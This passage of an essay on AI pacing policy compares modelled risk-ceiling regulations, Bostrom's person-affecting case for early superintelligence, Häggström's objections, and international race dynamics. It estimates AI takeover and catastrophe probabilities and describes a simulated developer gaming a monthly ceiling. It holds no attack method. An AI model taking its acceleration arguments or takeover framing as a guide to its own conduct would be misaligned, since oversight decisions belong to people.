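At the fitted productivity, the version with the smaller loss of services lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent and gives up 4.1 percent of five-year services, or about 0.06 percent for each percentage point of risk removed. Going from 8 to 2 percent gives up another 8.9 percent, or about 1.5 percent per point, which is about 24 times as much. It also gives up the remaining half of two-year services and adds another 4.5 months of delay.

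To judge whether that is too much, let N be the harm of a catastrophe, measured in multiples of the value of five years of AI services. Removing six percentage points of risk is worth 0.06 × N and gives up 0.089 in the same units, so the two are equal when N is about 1.5. On almost any view, a permanent loss of human control would be worse than losing 1.5 times the value of those services. At these risks, then, the cautious version is worth the lost services, although a country might still need the extra 4.5 months of lead for something else.

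The answer changes if AI is less dangerous to begin with. Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, lowering the ceiling in proportion. The necessary productivity stayed at 0.57 and the cautious version still worked from 0.69, because the final model still had to become 57 times safer. The services lost also stay the same, but the last step removes much less risk. Scaling Gan's hazards gives these approximate figures:

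| Risk at full speed | Risk under the cheaper version | Risk under the cautious version | N at which the last step breaks even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 8% | 2% | 1.5 |
| 25% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 7 |
| 10% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 40 |

Someone who puts the full-speed risk at 5 percent could reasonably reject the cautious version and still support the cheaper one, which breaks even at an N of about 0.9.

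If the regulator instead kept the ceiling at 0.0492 when the full-speed risk was 25 percent, the final model would need to become only about 12 times safer, and the productivity required by Gan's formula would fall to 0.35. The promise would be easier to keep but much looser relative to the danger.

Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would reduce the services lost to protection. A regulator who can't rule out a productivity of 0.69 has to use the cautious version and give up 13 percent of five years of services. Ruling out everything below the fitted value would reduce that loss to 4.1 percent. A reliable measurement could therefore save almost nine percent of those services, but nobody yet knows how to make one.

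### What a monthly ceiling guarantees

The risks of 8 and 2 percent come from doing a lot of safety research early. The ceiling alone doesn't guarantee risks anywhere near that low. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 for all 30 months, it would add up to 1.48, which is a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than the 75 percent at full speed.

A company could come close to that bound without breaking the rule. Gan simulated a developer that slows down only when it reaches the ceiling, then moves the freed computing power into safety research. At the fitted productivity, the developer stayed within the 12-month deadline but still had a 64.5 percent chance of catastrophe. When Gan halved the productivity and kept the full-speed risk at 75 percent, the same behaviour caused a 25-month delay and raised the risk to about 82 percent, because the developer spent so long just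 below the ceiling.

To guarantee a total risk of at most 10 percent over 30 months, a regulator would have to set the monthly ceiling at about 0.0035. By Gan's formula, a company would need at least 28 months of safety research to meet that ceiling, at the fitted productivity and with all its computing power. A simpler rule would limit the total directly, as a budget that the company uses up month by month. A company that had used most of its budget early would then have to be safer later, whereas a monthly ceiling would stay the same however much risk the company had already taken.

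### Lives lost while waiting

Counting only lost services leaves out the people who die before a treatment arrives. About 170,000 people die every day, so about 62 million would die during a one-year delay. Nobody knows how many of those deaths advanced AI could have prevented, but Bostrom argues that the number could be very large. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

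His calculation is *person-affecting*, meaning it counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old today, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once.

In the simplest case, the choice is between launching now and never launching. With a chance x of failure, launching gives people a longer expected life if

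(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If successful AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait when safety research keeps lowering the risk. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today and r the rate at which the risk falls. The yearly death rate is m₀ before a successful launch (1/40) and m₁ after it (1/1,400). The best delay in years is

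t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The next table applies it to an initial risk of 50 percent.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The longest delays come when research moves at an intermediate speed. If it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done. These figures are based on a steady rate of progress, unlike the later models behind Bostrom's advice to hurry and then pause briefly.

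Slowing down is easier to justify on the person-affecting view than its 97 percent figure suggests. In this model, existing people lose at most about 0.2 percent of their expected future for each month of delay. The version of Gan's policy with a 7.5-month delay therefore has to lower the risk by about 1.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. It lowers the risk by well over that amount at every full-speed risk in the earlier table, even if we treat Gan's catastrophe as the death of everyone alive.

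The further 4.5 months in the cautious version must lower the risk by about 0.9 percentage points to be worthwhile for someone who counts only existing people. They lower it by six points when the full-speed risk is 75 percent and by about 1.3 when it is 25 percent. When the full-speed risk is 10 percent or less, they lower it by half a point at most, so that person would choose the shorter version. On these figures, supporters of a delay of about a year and people worried about deaths from ordinary causes disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is and how well safety research works.

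The best delay varies a lot between people. With a 50 percent initial risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the formula gives a delay of about four months for a person with 10 years left to live and almost 13 years for a person with 60 years left. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay for society as a whole.

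Some of his adjustments lengthen the best wait. Discounting future years of life by 3 percent a year raises it from 9.4 to 11.3 years in the 10 percent row. He also allows for people valuing an extra year less when they already expect to live a long time, since few would accept a coin toss that could either double their remaining life or end it. His adjustment for this lowers the 97 percent limit in the choice between now and never only to about 93 percent.

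Counting future generations changes the answer much more. If humanity could otherwise last a million years, a one-year delay loses about a millionth of its future, while extinction loses all of it. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.0001 percentage points. Bostrom similarly argued in 2003 that very long delays could be best if they reduced existential risk. This reasoning wouldn't justify waiting forever, because a permanent ban would also lose much of what humanity could achieve, and other dangers continue in the meantime.

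### Objections to counting only the living

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says Bostrom has long influenced his views on AI but calls the paper's acceleration "abhorrent". He first objects that the paper leaves out future people. Bostrom states this limit openly, but Häggström thinks it lets him promote a reckless policy and then deny having recommended it. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and postponing the one that counts future generations, which may never appear.

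The analysis also mostly measures people's well-being and ignores what they want. Many people care about their descendants or about humanity continuing, whether or not they live to see it. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Overriding people's wishes on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests would be paternalistic, and it would put everyone's lives at stake.

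Häggström's third objection is that nobody has asked the world's population for its consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would be too much, because it would amount to a ban, but he wants consent from a solid majority. He also fears that policymakers will take the calculations literally.

Bostrom anticipated part of this. In a preface to the version he posted on a forum, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. He had planned to include an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, but left it out because the paper was already long. He adds that other important factors would affect which timing is best overall. In the paper, he writes that its models don't imply any particular policy.

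Bostrom has answered similar complaints. He argues that philosophers often work out what follows from an established position without endorsing it, and that several of his earlier papers did this for the view that counts all future people. He thinks governments act more as if they wanted to benefit their current citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. He also denies that the 97 percent figure shows what risk is acceptable, since it comes from a deliberately simple model that the later models improve on.

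Bostrom is probably right about how governments behave, but giving future people less weight is very different from giving them none. Governments plan for nuclear waste that will outlast everyone now alive, and hardly any politician would be indifferent to human extinction even if today's voters lived happily. Even a modest concern for humanity's survival lowers the amount of risk a delay must remove to be worthwhile. If people cared about it as much as about all the years that existing people might live, a month of delay would have to remove only about 0.1 points of risk instead of 0.2.

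The simplest model also has a consequence that few people would accept. Bostrom notes that the risk in the model could be read as the share of people who die rather than the chance that everyone does. On that reading, killing 96 percent of humanity for certain would be worthwhile if the other 4 percent then lived for 1,400 years. This is a good reason not to use average life expectancy as the only measure, although the deaths during a delay still matter.

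Bostrom's replies don't settle the question of consent. Consent is also a problem for a long delay, since people who are dying now haven't agreed to wait. But a government can end a delay if its citizens object, whereas extinction is permanent.

### The lead as a budget

A country can't replenish its lead once it runs out, so it is useful to work out how much of it a pause would use up. By the AI Futures Project's estimates, the American lead over China of four to eight months would last about a year if American companies stopped developing AI. If China closed the gap at a steady rate, the US would lose between a third and two thirds of a month of lead for each month of a complete halt.

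Gan's 12-month deadline therefore uses the whole budget. The version of his policy that uses less time leaves 4.5 months, which the regulator could draw on if a test gave a worrying result late in the takeoff. One drawback of removing the last six points of risk is that it leaves the regulator no reserve for such a surprise.

Delay sacrifices less when security is poor, because a lead that thieves can take isn't worth much. Suppose the US is eight months ahead and there is a 50 percent chance that China steals the most dangerous model as soon as it exists. The expected lead is then four months. Now suppose American companies stop for four months and use the time to cut the chance of theft to 10 percent. If each month stopped shortens the lead by two thirds of a month, the lead without theft falls to 5.3 months, but the expected lead rises to 4.8 months. The chances of theft are invented,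 and the gain disappears if four months of work only cuts the chance to 30 percent.

Using the whole budget well might still leave a very high risk. In the AI Futures Project's example, even good domestic regulation leaves about a 40 percent chance of an AI takeover. The group notes that its example limit of 1 percent a month is high compared with aviation, where US regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

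Whether a year can achieve much more than that again depends on safety productivity. At the fitted value, a year is enough for Gan's cautious version to reach the 2 percent ceiling. At a quarter of that value, reaching the same ceiling takes at least 69 months of safety research, and so more than four years of delay. Lifland believes that a very low risk requires many years, which fits the second case much better. The AI Futures Project thinks domestic pacing can gain about a year at most if China doesn't also slow down, while international agreements could gain years and perhaps decades.

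Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, points out that if everyone is racing, a leader who slows down alone may not have much time, even if they are all racing to build a lead they can use for safety.

An agreement doesn't have to use up the lead, since the rival slows down too. Carlsmith gives an example in which a country's best choice depends on what its rival does, although many people assume that racing always pays off. The risk of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. A country that expects its rival to race has good reason to race as well. But if the rival is holding back, racing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which can easily outweigh the advantage of winning. Each side may then be willing to slow down as long as it believes the other will,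 though this fails if either government thinks the danger is imaginary.

Carlsmith worries most that enforcing an agreement to slow AI would concentrate power and centralise AI development, and that a badly made agreement would give authoritarian governments an advantage. He still wants countries to develop the ability to slow down. But he accepts that, as people learn more, the available forms of restraint could turn out to do more harm than good, even if AI still poses a serious risk.
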